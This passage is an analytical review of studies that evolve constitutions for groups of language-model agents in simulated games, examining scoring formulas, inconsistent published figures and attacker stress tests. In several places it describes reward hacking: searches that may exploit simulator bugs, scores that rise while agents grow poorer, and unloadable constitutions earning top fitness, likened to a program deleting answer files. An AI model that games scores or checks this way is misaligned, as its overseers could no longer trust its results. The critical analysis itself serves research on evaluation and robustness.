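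Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts this with GPT-4o's last place in the donor game and suggests that cooperation depends on a model's generation. The game may matter just as much. In an earlier study with the same prisoner's dilemma set-up, GPT-4o's unrevised cooperative strategies won 53% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.4 Mini's unrevised ones. The 70% result dropped to 42% when each move had a 10% chance of being accidentally reversed.

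Differences between generations can still be large. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, but was 48% with the larger GPT-5.4. Cooperation rose over successive generations of Google's models. Size has no consistent effect either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents chose how much to contribute to a common fund. As models got larger, final contributions fell from 100% to 0% in one family and rose from 48% to 79% in another family from the same laboratory.

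Group size can matter as much as the model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) let simulated users copy the agents that had earned the most for others, using three recent models and three games. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in every game. In groups of four, cooperation partly recovered in two of the games, because small cooperative groups could outperform selfish ones.

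### A shared resource without stated payoffs

A language model that recognizes a famous game may simply recall how people are supposed to play it. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to reduce this problem by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents harvest from a shared stock, such as a fishery, and have to work out the consequences from what happens. If R is the stock left after a harvest, K the most the environment can support and r the growth rate, the stock grows before the next round by

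r × R × (1 − R/K)

With K = 100 and r = 0.5, a stock of 50 grows by 12.5, but a stock of 10 grows by only 4.5. Agents that take too much now will therefore have less to take later.

In each round, agents decide how hard to harvest and may pay to punish others. They also learn how their peers are doing, so they can imitate the successful ones. Finally, each agent proposes a group norm in plain language, and they vote on which to adopt. The winning text goes into everyone's instructions for the next round. This resembles a search over constitutions, except that the agents who live under the rule also choose it.

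Gupta and colleagues started societies with either altruistic or selfish agents and with either rich or scarce resources. The language models differed systematically in how well their agents sustained cooperation and formed norms. Gupta and colleagues had first checked the simulator against findings from research on people, such as that cooperation fades when punishment is no longer possible. Those checks used simple programmed agents that copied each other's strategies and punished anyone who exceeded a numerical limit. The language-model agents judged violations for themselves and learned from descriptions of their peers, so the checks offer only limited support for their results.

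The study measured how long a society lasted and its efficiency, the ratio of its harvest to the best sustainable harvest. An efficiency above 1 means the agents are taking more than the fishery can sustain. A search that maximized efficiency alone over a short run could therefore select norms that empty the fishery. Measuring survival as well helps only if the run is long enough for the stock to collapse.

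Claims about which models can manage such a resource have also quickly become outdated. Experiments with GovSim, an earlier fishery game, had suggested that only the largest models could sustain the fish stock. *Reproducibility Study* repeated the experiments with newer models and disputes this, because some recent smaller models also succeeded.

### From one simulated society to another

A single successful run shows that a norm can arise in a given set-up. A few failures are enough to refute a general claim, as when Vallinder and Hughes say that their results disprove the idea that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation. That conclusion stands even though the models are old. Showing that a norm usually arises takes many runs, and showing that it would arise elsewhere also requires changing the parts of the simulation that nobody thought important.

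Many runs with the same result can still mislead if the population is the wrong size. Anagnou and Salge describe work by Flint and colleagues on agents that must agree on one of two words. Small populations can settle on different words in different runs. Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word, because interaction amplifies slight preferences in the model. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. For the large populations, the researchers used simple simulated agents based on each model's measured choices. A constitution evolved for six agents could therefore have quite different effects on six hundred, and running the six-agent game more often would not reveal the difference.

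## A controlled experiment: an evolved constitution for language-model agents

Kumar and colleagues presented their constitution search at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. They also tested three rule sets that no search had produced, to compare with the evolved rules. They published enough detail for outsiders to examine the score and check some of the figures, but several figures are inconsistent with each other.

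### The game

The game takes place on a grid of 36 squares. Three agents belong to Team Shelter, which needs 150 units of wood, and three to Team Market, which needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems. Each agent can see only its own square and the eight around it. On each of the 40 turns, all agents simultaneously take one action each. An agent can move one square, gather a resource, deposit it in its team's project, give it away, send a message or rest. It can also steal, which works 40% of the time, or attack, which has a 25% chance of eliminating the victim.

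Every ten turns, a part of the program called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least so far, so four of the six agents are gone after turn 40. Survival therefore depends on rank. This sets each agent's interest against the group's, because an agent can improve its rank either by depositing more or by holding a rival back.

One language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, played all six agents and rewrote the constitutions. The search started from a hostile constitution and ran for 30 rounds on three islands, with two games per candidate. It cost $50 to $100 in fees.

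Kumar and colleagues compared the winner with three other constitutions. The adversarial one told agents to attack or steal from the other team whenever possible, hoard resources and put their own survival first. Another consisted of the principles "be helpful", "be harmless" and "be honest", each with a few sentences of explanation. The last was a set of five rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt after reading a description of the game. Each constitution got ten games:

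| Constitution | Stability Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written once by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

Social actions are messages and gifts. The gap between the evolved rules and the others is far too large to be luck, since the worst game under the evolved rules scored 0.550 and the best under "helpful, harmless, honest" scored 0.35. The ten games for the evolved rules include the two that the search used to select those rules, so the optimizer's curse inflates the average slightly. If the published averages are right, the other eight games averaged about 0.551.

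The evolved constitution has seven rules, in this order of priority:

1. **Deposit First.** An agent carrying anything its team needs deposits it immediately and does not move or gather on that turn.
2. **Survival Focus.** It keeps its deposits above those of its lowest teammate.
3. **Gather & Deposit.** If it is carrying nothing useful and is standing on a needed resource, it gathers. Team Market takes stone before gems.
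4. **Dynamic Targeting.** It moves towards whatever its team is shortest of, and picks a neighbouring square if a teammate is already heading for the same one.
5. **Share Resources.** It gives any surplus to a nearby teammate.
6. **Report Rich Cluster.** It broadcasts only from a square with at least two needed units.
7. **Conflict Avoidance.** It does not attack or steal unless another agent has directly attacked it in the same turn.

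### How the search got there, and the runs that failed

The winning search improved in a few large jumps:

| Round | Best score | Productivity | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 9% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.147 | 9% | 29% |
| 11 | 0.254 | 31% | 33% |
| 18 | 0.517 | 83% | 25% |
| 23 | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the jump at round 18 to Dynamic Targeting and the one at round 23 to Deposit First.

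The researchers ran five searches. Three used a single island and reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255. The last of these got stuck with constitutions under which agents spent 65% of their actions on messages and gifts. The two searches with three islands reached 0.577 and 0.530, and the researchers conclude that several islands help a search move on from such constitutions. But a three-island search also tests three new constitutions per round instead of one, which may explain its higher score. The second three-island search allows a fairer comparison because it stopped after 11 rounds, having tested about as many constitutions as a single-island search does in 30. It did about as well as the best single-island search and much better than the other two, but a single run isn't enough to establish that the extra islands helped.

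An appendix lists further failures, which papers in this field have often left out. In an early attempt, five islands exchanged half of their members at a time, and the search converged too soon. The "Altruistic Helper" constitution scored 0.22 because agents gave resources to each other instead of depositing them. Agents under "Strategic Communicator" spent 60% of their turns on messages, and those under "Aggressive Defender" escalated into all-out conflict and scored 0.05. The search stagnated when the rewriting model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, was 0.3, and it destroyed good solutions when the temperature was 1.5. The list includes no exploits of the simulator.

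### Why did the evolved rules do better?

Kumar and colleagues argue that specific rules make agents predictable. If everyone follows Deposit First, an agent that sees a teammate carrying wood can predict its next move, and neither needs to send a message. Vague principles leave agents to work out what being helpful means. In one game under "helpful, harmless, honest", an agent carrying wood decided that honesty called for sharing information, so it used its turn to announce that it was about to deposit the wood.

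That example also suggests a simpler explanation. A message takes up a whole turn in this game, so an agent that stays silent gets more work done even if its teammates can't predict its actions. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by letting agents send messages without losing a turn, or by giving one agent different rules from the rest. They did neither, nor did they test the seven rules one at a time.

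Reduced communication also seems to account for only a small part of the improvement. Between rounds 11 and 18, productivity rose from 31% to 83%, while social actions fell only from 33% to 25%. By round 23, social actions had almost disappeared, and productivity had risen by another 12 points. Better choices about where to go and what to gather probably mattered more, although Kumar and colleagues call the drop in communication their most counter-intuitive finding.

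The comparison with Claude is less informative than it looks. According to the paper, Claude had explicit knowledge of the objective, but the prompt it received doesn't mention the Stability Score and says that there is no explicit winner. Claude also had only one attempt, while the evolved constitution was the best of about 90 candidates in the best of five searches. The result shows that repeated feedback on a score beats a single attempt by a model that hasn't seen the score. We don't know how well Claude would have done with the formula and a few tries. "Helpful, harmless, honest" is an even weaker comparison because it wasn't written for this game.

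In their conference summary, Kumar and colleagues also stress that the rules can be "inspected, audited, and revised". This is an advantage over a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers. Anyone can read Rule 6 to see when it permits a broadcast, and can change the threshold from two units to five.

But reading a rule isn't always enough to tell what it does. Rule 7 seems to allow self-defence, but all the agents choose their actions at the same moment, so an agent can't know it is under attack until it has already chosen. Taken literally, the exception never applies. No game under the evolved rules tested it either, because all six agents followed the same constitution and none attacked. In a setting where agents can see an attack coming, the exception would apply, and the failure of "Aggressive Defender" suggests that the results could be bad.

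Deposit First depends on the simulation too. The rule forbids an agent carrying wood to move, which makes sense only if the agent can deposit from wherever it is. Agents under the evolved rules took an average of 1.1 turns to deposit gathered resources, so they probably could deposit from anywhere. In a warehouse with a single loading bay, an agent that followed the rule literally would never reach the bay. A language model might well read the rule less literally. Niranjani and colleagues used the same rules in a later version of the game, with a prompt that told agents to walk to their project before depositing, and the agents still got most of the work done. Either the agents did not follow the rule literally or the program let them deposit without walking there.

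### What the Stability Score rewards

The Overseer always eliminates four agents, so two of the six survive under any constitution that keeps agents from killing each other. Survival is then ⅓ and contributes 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1 to the score, whatever else the rules say. For every non-violent constitution, the formula reduces to

S = 0.1 + 0.5 × productivity − 0.2 × conflict

The maximum is 0.6. A search can get closer to it only by raising productivity or reducing the remaining conflict.

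Kumar and colleagues include survival in the score out of concern for the worst-off, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. But no constitution can save any of the four agents that the Overseer removes, so the survival term only penalizes killings. Rule 2 may make all the agents work harder, but it can't save more of them. It requires every agent to stay above the lowest depositor on its team, and at least one agent on each team must fail to do that, unless they tie.

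The score penalizes attacks and thefts heavily. The program divides their total number by ten and caps the result at 1, so each of the first ten lowers the score by 0.02. A unit of wood adds 0.5/300, or about 0.0017, so one attack cancels out 12 units. If the attack kills, the lost survivor lowers the score by another 0.05. With penalties this large, it is unsurprising that the search eliminated conflict within a few rounds. Agents under "helpful, harmless, honest" had none to begin with. Because of the cap, however, the eleventh attack in a game doesn't lower the score unless it kills someone, and a society with fifty thefts gets the same penalty as one with ten.

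The floor at zero also hides differences between constitutions. The adversarial constitution earned 0.131 for productivity and lost 0.2 for conflict, for a total of −0.069, which was recorded as 0. A somewhat less violent version could also have scored 0, and the search would then not have favored it. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, removed the floor so that a search could still distinguish between losing constitutions.

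Rule 7 ends with the reason "Minimizing conflict protects score." The model that rewrote the constitutions had seen each parent's score and conflict rate, and it passed the evaluation criteria on to the agents. The reason does no harm in this game, because attacks and thefts do lower the score. But it gives an agent no grounds for avoiding harms that the score leaves out, such as sending a rival to an empty quarry. An agent that followed this reasoning might also stop avoiding conflict once the conflict penalty had reached its cap. There is no evidence that any agent reasoned this way, but the rule shows that the content of a fitness function can end up in a norm.

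To check that the result didn't depend on their choice of weights, Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations. The evolved rules always came first, "helpful, harmless, honest" second and the adversarial rules last. But the evolved rules would have come first under any positive weights, because their productivity was the highest of the three and neither of the others did better on survival or conflict. Repeating the search with different weights, or with a term for honesty, would be more informative.

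The score also differs from the study's definition of success, which requires both projects to be complete and at least one agent on each team to be alive at the end. The score doesn't account for which teams the survivors belong to. The highest score in the ten games was 0.570, which corresponds to 94% productivity, so no game finished both projects.

The missing part may have been the gems. The lowest score, 0.550, corresponds to a productivity of exactly 90%, which is what the teams would get for delivering all of the wood and stone but no gems, if every unit counts equally. In Niranjani and colleagues' later game, five of the ten runs under these rules also ended at exactly 90%. Rule 3 puts stone before gems, and there is little reason to change that order for the sake of the score, since gems make up only a tenth of the units, though someone who needed a finished market would have a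 reason to change it.

### Figures that do not fit together

The checks that follow are this reference's own calculations. Kumar and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

Six agents act during the first ten turns, five during the next ten, then four, then three. The total number of agent-turns in a game without killings is

10 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3) = 180

According to the published rules, an agent takes one action per turn and gathers one unit at a time. If the agents only gathered, they would have 180 units, or 60% of the 300 that the projects need. If each unit also takes a turn to deposit, the limit is 90 units, or 30%. The published productivity of 91% implies about 274 units, more than either limit.

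The way the program combines stone and gems can't explain this. Even if gems counted for half of Team Market's progress, making each gem worth much more than a stone, spending all 180 agent-turns on gathering the most valuable units would bring productivity to only 75%.

The published counts of gathering and depositing are also puzzling. Under the evolved rules, the average agent gathered 15.3 times and deposited 18.3 times, although it should have to gather something before it can deposit anything. For six agents, that makes about 202 actions, which is more than the 180 available even if no agent ever moved. Perhaps the averages describe only agents that lasted all 40 turns. Gathering and depositing would then take up 33.6 of those turns, and the reported share of social and idle actions would account for the other 6.4, so these agents would never have moved.

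The other constitutions have the same problem. The table compares the number of productive actions possible in 180 agent-turns, given the published percentages, with the number of units implied by the published productivity. Productive actions include moving towards resources as well as gathering and depositing them.

| Constitution | Productive actions | Units implied | Deposits by six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
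| Adversarial | 68 at most | 79 | 2 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 45 | 89 | 40 |
| Written once by Claude | 66 | 152 | not published |
| Evolved | 151 | 274 | 110 |

In every row, the agents delivered more units than they took productive actions. The adversarial agents supposedly delivered 79 units in about two deposits.

Undocumented yields are one possible explanation. If an agent can pick up everything on a square at once, a few trips could supply hundreds of units. The documentation is inconsistent about carrying capacity, which is unlimited in an appendix but one resource at a time in the prompt for Claude. The supply must also have differed from the table of starting quantities, which allows at most 42 units of wood, 42 of stone and 9 gems on the whole grid. Resources reappear at random according to that prompt, which doesn't give a rate. In one logged game, an agent reported 5 units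 of stone on a square at turn 26 and 10 at turn 28, although no stone square starts with more than 7.

Reporting errors are another possibility, and the paper contains several figures that can't all be right, or that at least need an explanation:

- Productivity under the adversarial rules is 26% in the main results and 2% in the record of the search.
- The share of social actions under "helpful, harmless, honest" is 62.2% in one place and between 42% and 45% in another.
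- The first single-island search has a best score of 0.364 in the results, but the list of failures says it converged at 0.18.
- The two games played during the search averaged 0.577. The ten games in the final results supposedly include them, yet the highest of the ten is 0.570.

The remaining possibility is that the search exploited a flaw in the simulator. As an invented example, suppose the program credits a deposit but sometimes fails to remove the goods from the agent's inventory. Agents could then deposit more often than they gathered, and a rule like Deposit First would score extremely well because of the bug. That would be the same kind of exploit that Sims's twitching swimmers used. The other constitutions show the same discrepancy even though no search shaped their rules, which is some evidence that such an exploit isn't the whole explanation. But a flaw could be present in every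 game and still reward some constitutions much more than others.

The follow-up by Kumar, Singh and colleagues makes it less likely that the explanation is a misprint in a single table. Their version of the grid keeps the basic actions but has no Overseer. Each side has three agents and 40 turns, or 120 agent-turns, and projects that need 300 units. In one generation, the side using the evolved constitution scored 0.725. Even with every agent alive and no fighting among teammates, this score requires a productivity of at least 85%, or 255 units. Agents were again delivering about two units per turn, so the cause is probably something the two simulations share, perhaps a generous gathering rule or a bug.

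The code, or a complete log of one game, would probably settle the question quickly. Kumar and colleagues promised to release their code on publication and repeated the promise in the follow-up, but no public release seems to exist as of December 2026. Without it, nobody outside the team can say which explanation is right, so this search does not belong among the documented exploits. The evolved rules may well be better than the other three sets in this simulator, since all four faced the same program, but the published figures do not show that the rules would reach 91%, or even 60%, in the game the paper describes.

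### What the experiment leaves open

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge some limits: they studied six agents on a small grid with one kind of task, and the Overseer is an artificial pressure that may have no counterpart elsewhere. They leave larger populations, other environments and comparisons with strategies such as tit-for-tat to future work. Later experiments by overlapping teams changed the incentives and added attackers, which covered part of this.

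Some gaps get less attention in the paper. The description of the grid lists a single random seed. If that seed fixed the resource positions, all ten games took place on the map on which the rules had evolved. This was probably not a serious problem, because the same rules still did well when Niranjani and colleagues later varied the positions. It is harder to say how much the winning rules' success depended on GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote them and also played every agent that followed them, since a model may be unusually good at following instructions in its own style. Nobody knows whether a second successful search would find similar rules, because the researchers validated only one winner.

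The lack of lying in the experiment is also weak evidence that the search would avoid deceptive rules in a game that rewards communication. Agents under the evolved rules sent almost no messages, so they had few opportunities to lie. They all followed the same constitution, so no group was using different rules to exploit the rest.

No deployed system is publicly known to take its rules from a search like this one. People typically write such rules, according to *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes another automated way of producing constitutions. Niranjani and colleagues recommend evolved constitutions for stable, well-understood settings with a clear conflict between individual and group interests, but all their evidence comes from simulations.

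## Stress tests: evolved constitutions under changed incentives and under attack

Two follow-up studies from May 2026, by teams that overlap with the original team, tested evolved constitutions outside the conditions that produced them. One changed the payoffs of a game after the search finished, and the other added agents with hostile constitutions. Both used GPT-OSS-120B for every agent, as the original study did, so neither shows how another model would follow the same rules.

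### No rules, voted rules and evolved rules

Niranjani and colleagues compared three ways of governing groups of six agents. Some groups had no constitution. Others wrote their own from scratch. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and the group adopted, without debate, any change that got more votes for than against. The remaining groups received fixed rules that a search had evolved beforehand.

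Each kind of group played each of three games ten times. The grid world was the original game with 80 turns instead of 40. In the public goods game, players decided how much to contribute to a common pool. In the trading game, each player had a private stock of goods and a private goal, which they tried to reach by swapping with the others. All three games kept the Overseer. The Stability Score kept its formula, but productivity and conflict were defined differently in each game.

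| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly did best in the first two games, but the differences in trading were small enough to be due to chance. Niranjani and colleagues think no fixed rule helps much in trading, because a good offer depends on what the other trader needs and has done before.

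In this version of the grid world, agents could send a message and take a physical action in the same turn, so talking no longer used up turns they could have spent working. Productivity was 92% under the evolved rules and 62% without rules, so the evolved rules' advantage here can't come only from keeping agents quiet, which had been a possible explanation of the original result.

The grid scores are not comparable with the original ones because survival was zero in every run. This is consistent with the schedule, which removes an agent every ten turns and so eliminates all six by turn 60. With no survivors, the highest possible score was 0.5, and one run under the evolved rules reached it by finishing both projects. But the paper also reports that two agents survive and that groups voted eight times, although no agents should have been left for the last two votes.

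### When contributing stops paying

In the public goods game, every surviving player gets 10 tokens per round and contributes any number of them to the pool. The program multiplies the pool by m and splits it equally. The search ran with m = 1.5. If all six players contribute everything, the pool of 60 becomes 90 and each player gets 15. If one player contributes nothing, everyone gets 12.5 from the pool, but that player also keeps the original 10 and ends up with 22.5. Each player therefore gains by keeping the tokens, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

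The evolved constitution had three rules. Agents had to contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce that they would do so, and punish anyone who had contributed less in the previous round. An agent could punish only once per round, spending one token to remove three from the target.

Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules. At m = 0.75, if all players contribute everything, their 60 tokens become 45 and each player gets 7.5, less than the 10 each would have by keeping their tokens. The groups that voted on their rules wrote new ones under each multiplier.

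The table shows the average scores, with average wealth per player in brackets. The paper doesn't list wealth, but it can be calculated from each run's productivity figures.

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (284 tokens) | 0.380 (338 tokens) | 0.470 (444 tokens) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (261 tokens) | 0.465 (292 tokens) | 0.475 (300 tokens) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (251 tokens) | 0.536 (263 tokens) | 0.477 (226 tokens) |

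The first row comes from new runs, which gave almost the same averages as the first comparison. At 0.75, the evolved rules went from first place to last.

Their score barely moved even though their followers lost about half their wealth. Productivity is average wealth divided by what a player would earn if everyone contributed everything for all 40 rounds, which is 40 × 10m, or 400m, where m is the multiplier. When the multiplier falls, the divisor falls too, so the score hardly reflects the lost wealth.

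The calculation also has to allow for the Overseer. Players who leave after rounds 10, 20 and 30 keep their wealth but stop earning, so the average player earns for 30 of the 40 rounds. Under full contribution, productivity is

(30 × 10m) / 400m = 0.75

The multiplier m cancels out. Two of the six players survive, which adds 0.1, so the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475 for any m. The published averages are 0.470, 0.475 and 0.477.

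If everyone keeps everything instead, the average player ends up with 300 tokens at any multiplier. Productivity is then 300/(400m), or 0.75/m. Lowering m from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore raises the score from a poor 0.35 to 0.60, the highest possible, even though the players behave the same way and end up with the same number of tokens.

Anyone monitoring only the score of a group under the evolved rules would have seen a slight improvement when the multiplier fell to 0.75. If the yardstick had stayed at 600 tokens, its value for m = 1.5, the score would have dropped from 0.470 to about 0.29. Comparing the groups showed that the evolved rules had become the worst choice, but the scores still misrepresented how the groups were doing. For example, the score of groups without rules rose from 0.332 to 0.513 even though those groups became poorer.

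This also weakens the claim that voted rules adapt to the incentives. Niranjani and colleagues point out that groups with voted rules beat groups without rules at every multiplier, and this holds in tokens too. But at a multiplier of 0.75, members of the voted-rule groups ended up with 263 tokens each, when players who never contributed or punished would have had 300. The voted rules did not adapt very well, though they did better than the evolved rules, which couldn't change.

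Under the evolved rules, agents still contributed about 98% or 99% of their tokens when the multiplier was 0.75. According to the paper, agents could see the multiplier, though the only prompt it prints gives the value as 1.5. If they did see it, their general knowledge did not stop them from following a rule that made the whole group poorer, which is evidence against relying on language models to interpret a bad rule sensibly.

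Nothing in the search favored a more careful rule. Every candidate was tested at a multiplier of m = 1.5, so "contribute 10" and "contribute 10 if the pool multiplies contributions by more than 1" would have scored the same. The prompt for the model that rewrote the constitutions even included the multiplier and a statement that full contribution was best for the group. The resulting rule is brittle in the same way as Thompson's circuit, which worked only at the temperature of the lab, and neither depended on a bug.

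### Did the evolved rules need punishment?

None of the 30 voted constitutions included an instruction for agents to pay to punish each other, but the evolved public goods constitution did. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the difference in performance. They argue that members of a self-governing group are reluctant to approve sanctions against each other, and that this reluctance doesn't constrain an outside search.

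Twenty-nine of the voted constitutions included some kind of penalty, so they weren't lenient. Under one rule, the system would automatically deduct tokens from players who contributed too little. But no part of the program carried out these deductions, which could by itself explain why the agents' rules worked less well.

Only the public goods game let agents punish others at their own expense. Grid agents could attack each other, but traders had nothing similar. The most relevant evidence is therefore ten runs rather than 30. If each group had a 25% chance of adopting a punishment rule, all ten would still fail to adopt one about 6% of the time. The opposing claim, that evolution "reliably discovers" punishment, rests on one evolved constitution for this game.

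The two methods also had different information. The prompt for the search listed the punishment action and its costs, gave the formula for the score and explained the free-rider problem. The printed prompts for proposing and voting on rules contain none of this. The agents learned about punishment from the game instructions, but nothing reminded them of it when they wrote rules. A fairer test would give both methods the same description.

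The evolved punishment rule seems to have done almost nothing. All six agents contributed nearly everything, so there was hardly anyone to punish, and the scores show no sign of spending on punishment. The researchers didn't rerun the games without the rule, which would have shown whether the threat of punishment mattered.

Agents without rules did punish each other. The paper reports no punishment in any public goods run, but these groups' scores are slightly lower than their productivity and survival alone would give, which implies that they spent roughly 2% of their tokens on punishment. Each token spent this way destroys four in total, one from the punisher and three from the target. This may be why, at m = 1.5, these groups ended up with less than the 300 tokens each they would have had if everyone had kept everything.

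### The rule that says not to walk

In the grid world, the prompt required agents to walk to their project before depositing, while the Deposit First rule required them to deposit immediately without moving. The Market was several squares from the stone and gems its team needed. If the program enforced the location requirement and agents followed the rule literally, the Market team could have delivered almost nothing, yet productivity was 92%.

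Perhaps the agents took "immediately" to mean "as soon as you get there". Another evolved rule mentions the teammate "closest to the deposit point", so the model that wrote the rules may have assumed that location mattered.

The other possibility is that the program accepts deposits from anywhere. Kumar and colleagues' list of actions for the original game gives no location requirement for depositing, and one logged agent decides to deposit its wood immediately while on an ordinary square. If the later version works the same way, Deposit First saves agents the turns they would waste on walking if they believed the prompt. Part of the evolved rules' advantage would then come from a mismatch between the prompt and the program, and would disappear if someone fixed the mismatch. That would make Deposit First a mild simulator exploit. As with the original study's puzzling figures, outsiders would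 need the code to settle this.

### An opponent with no reason to attack

All the agents in these games followed the same constitution, so the games never tested the rules against agents that followed different ones. In the follow-up on arms races, Kumar and colleagues divided six agents into two factions, Blue and Red, each with its own constitution and building projects. The agents could not see who belonged to which faction. This game had no Overseer and a slightly larger grid, eight squares by eight.

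Each faction had its own Stability Score. Attacks on the other faction no longer counted as conflict, so only violence within a faction lowered its score. A faction that finished its projects, lost nobody and had no infighting would score 0.8.

In the first test, Blue kept the original evolved constitution. Red started with a version of the original study's adversarial rules, and a search rewrote them for 30 generations, selecting constitutions by Red's own score.

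Red became a second group of builders rather than attackers, because harming Blue used up turns without raising Red's score. Red's score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 in seven generations and then levelled off, while Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The correlation between the two scores was +0.088, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 30 generations.

The starting rules were hostile, but selection removed the hostility, so the constitution was mostly competing with neighbours that ignored it. The test could easily have been mistaken for a success because the constitution still held up after 30 generations of evolution.

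The researchers then changed Red's fitness to the difference between the scores:

Red's fitness = Red's score − Blue's score

Lowering Blue's score by 0.1 was now worth as much to Red as raising its own by 0.1. Blue's score became less steady and dropped to 0.537 in one generation, but Red never overtook it. Red trailed by 0.27 on average and by 0.079 at its closest, in generation 10. Kumar and colleagues describe the constitution as structurally resilient, but limit this claim to the amount of search they did.

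### Surviving a weak search

The same paper describes an attacker that easily defeats the constitution. The attacker is a program of about 20 lines that gathers nothing. It moves each Red agent towards the nearest agent outside its faction and attacks when the two are next to each other. It killed all three Blue agents by turn 8 and reduced Blue's score to zero.

This doesn't require clever tactics. An attack succeeds 25% of the time, so a kill takes four attacks on average and three kills take twelve. Three attackers can make twelve attacks in four turns, which leaves another four turns to reach their victims.

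The best attack a search finds shows only how vulnerable a constitution is at minimum, and a poor search can miss much worse attacks. This search was poor because 30 generations of evolution did not make Red more competitive. It trailed by 0.321 in the first generation and by 0.355 in the last. The constitution passed this test even though 20 lines of code could defeat it, so passing the test is little reason to trust another constitution.

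The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search. The hand-written program could already identify its allies, whereas Red's language-model agents had to work out who theirs were. The program also never paused its attack to gather wood or do anything else. Language models may also have been trained to avoid violence, even in games. Perhaps no written constitution could make these agents fight as well as the program did. But a real attacker would not have to use a constitution or a language model, so the limits of the search protected Blue only within the experiment.

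Blue's lead also depended on what Red was trying to do. In another experiment, the search ignored Red's own score and rewarded it purely for damage:

Red's fitness = 1 − Blue's score

Red started with rules about hunting Blue, stealing from it and not hitting its own members, but had no rules about gathering. Over the first five generations, Blue averaged 0.284 and Red 0.290. Blue's constitution, which had kept its lead for 30 generations in the earlier test, lost it almost immediately. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these attackers were still much weaker than the hand-written program, but argue that evolved attackers are useful because people can read their rules and try them on other constitutions.

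### Attackers that went back to work

The attackers then became less aggressive, although nothing rewarded them for it. The search scored each constitution on two games, so K was 2. Its best result came in generation 5, when Blue's score was down to 0.129. After that, Blue gradually recovered:

| Generations | Blue's average score | Red's average score | Red's average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
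| 1–5 | 0.284 | 0.290 | 5.6 |
| 6–10 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 6.0 |
| 11–15 | 0.288 | 0.311 | 5.8 |
| 16–20 | 0.387 | 0.370 | 6.0 |
| 21–25 | 0.352 | 0.386 | 7.0 |
| 26–30 | 0.492 | 0.419 | 8.6 |

Red's own score rose even though it had no effect on selection. According to Kumar and colleagues, the language model was putting productive rules back into the constitution. They say this "mode-regression" happens because the model tends to write productive rules regardless of the prompt, and because noisy scores prevent selection from reliably removing them.

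An invented example shows how these causes combine. Suppose a rewrite makes the attackers milder, which lowers their true fitness by 0.05, and scores in single games have a standard deviation of 0.1. If parent and child each play two games, the milder child will outscore its parent about 31% of the time. With five games each, this falls to about 21%. If most rewrites are milder than their parents, these mistakes push the search toward milder attackers and add up over many generations.

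When the researchers raised K from 2 to 5 games per candidate, the drift disappeared. Blue's score stayed between about 0.13 and 0.40 for all 30 generations. In the last generation, Red's fitness was 0.825, compared with 0.508 in the run with two games. The paper recommends at least five games per candidate for searches of this kind.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for the explanation is thin. The researchers also ran a search with K = 2 for 60 generations. It got its best result in generation 23, with Blue at 0.083, and later drifted back to a fitness of 0.516. Two runs with the same K therefore peaked 18 generations apart. The run with K = 5 lasted only 30 generations, so it might have drifted too if it had continued. Raising K also changed more than the noise. Because the researchers fixed the random seeds, the search learns from the same two seeds each time when K = 2, but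 from five different seeds when K = 5.

The drift suggests that language models resist writing purely hostile rules, but Red still did serious damage before it set in, and it may have disappeared with three more games per candidate. It is also a problem for anyone who uses evolved attackers to test a constitution, because a search with few games per candidate may produce mild attackers, which make the constitution look safer than it is. The test in which Red stayed 0.27 behind used K = 2.

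### Constitutions that would not load

Two searches in the same study failed for a different reason. The language model sometimes wrote a constitution with a syntax error, so the program could not load it and gave both factions a score of zero. Some of these broken constitutions won their round and became parents, and all their descendants were broken too. One search recovered after nine generations, but the other did not.

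Kumar and colleagues blame the lack of a check before saving a constitution, along with the small number of games. The fitness functions may also have contributed. In the search that recovered, Red's fitness was 1 minus Blue's score. If the program applied this formula to the recorded zero, a constitution that failed to load received the maximum fitness of 1. In the other search, fitness was the difference between the factions' scores. Two recorded zeros would give a fitness of zero, which is higher than the fitness of any faction that is behind.

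The paper doesn't say whether the program calculated fitness this way for broken constitutions. If it did, crashing was one of the best strategies, and the case closely resembles the GenProg case, in which a program deleted the answer files and got a perfect score. The researchers have since added a syntax check, which should fix the problem either way.

### Making attacks harder

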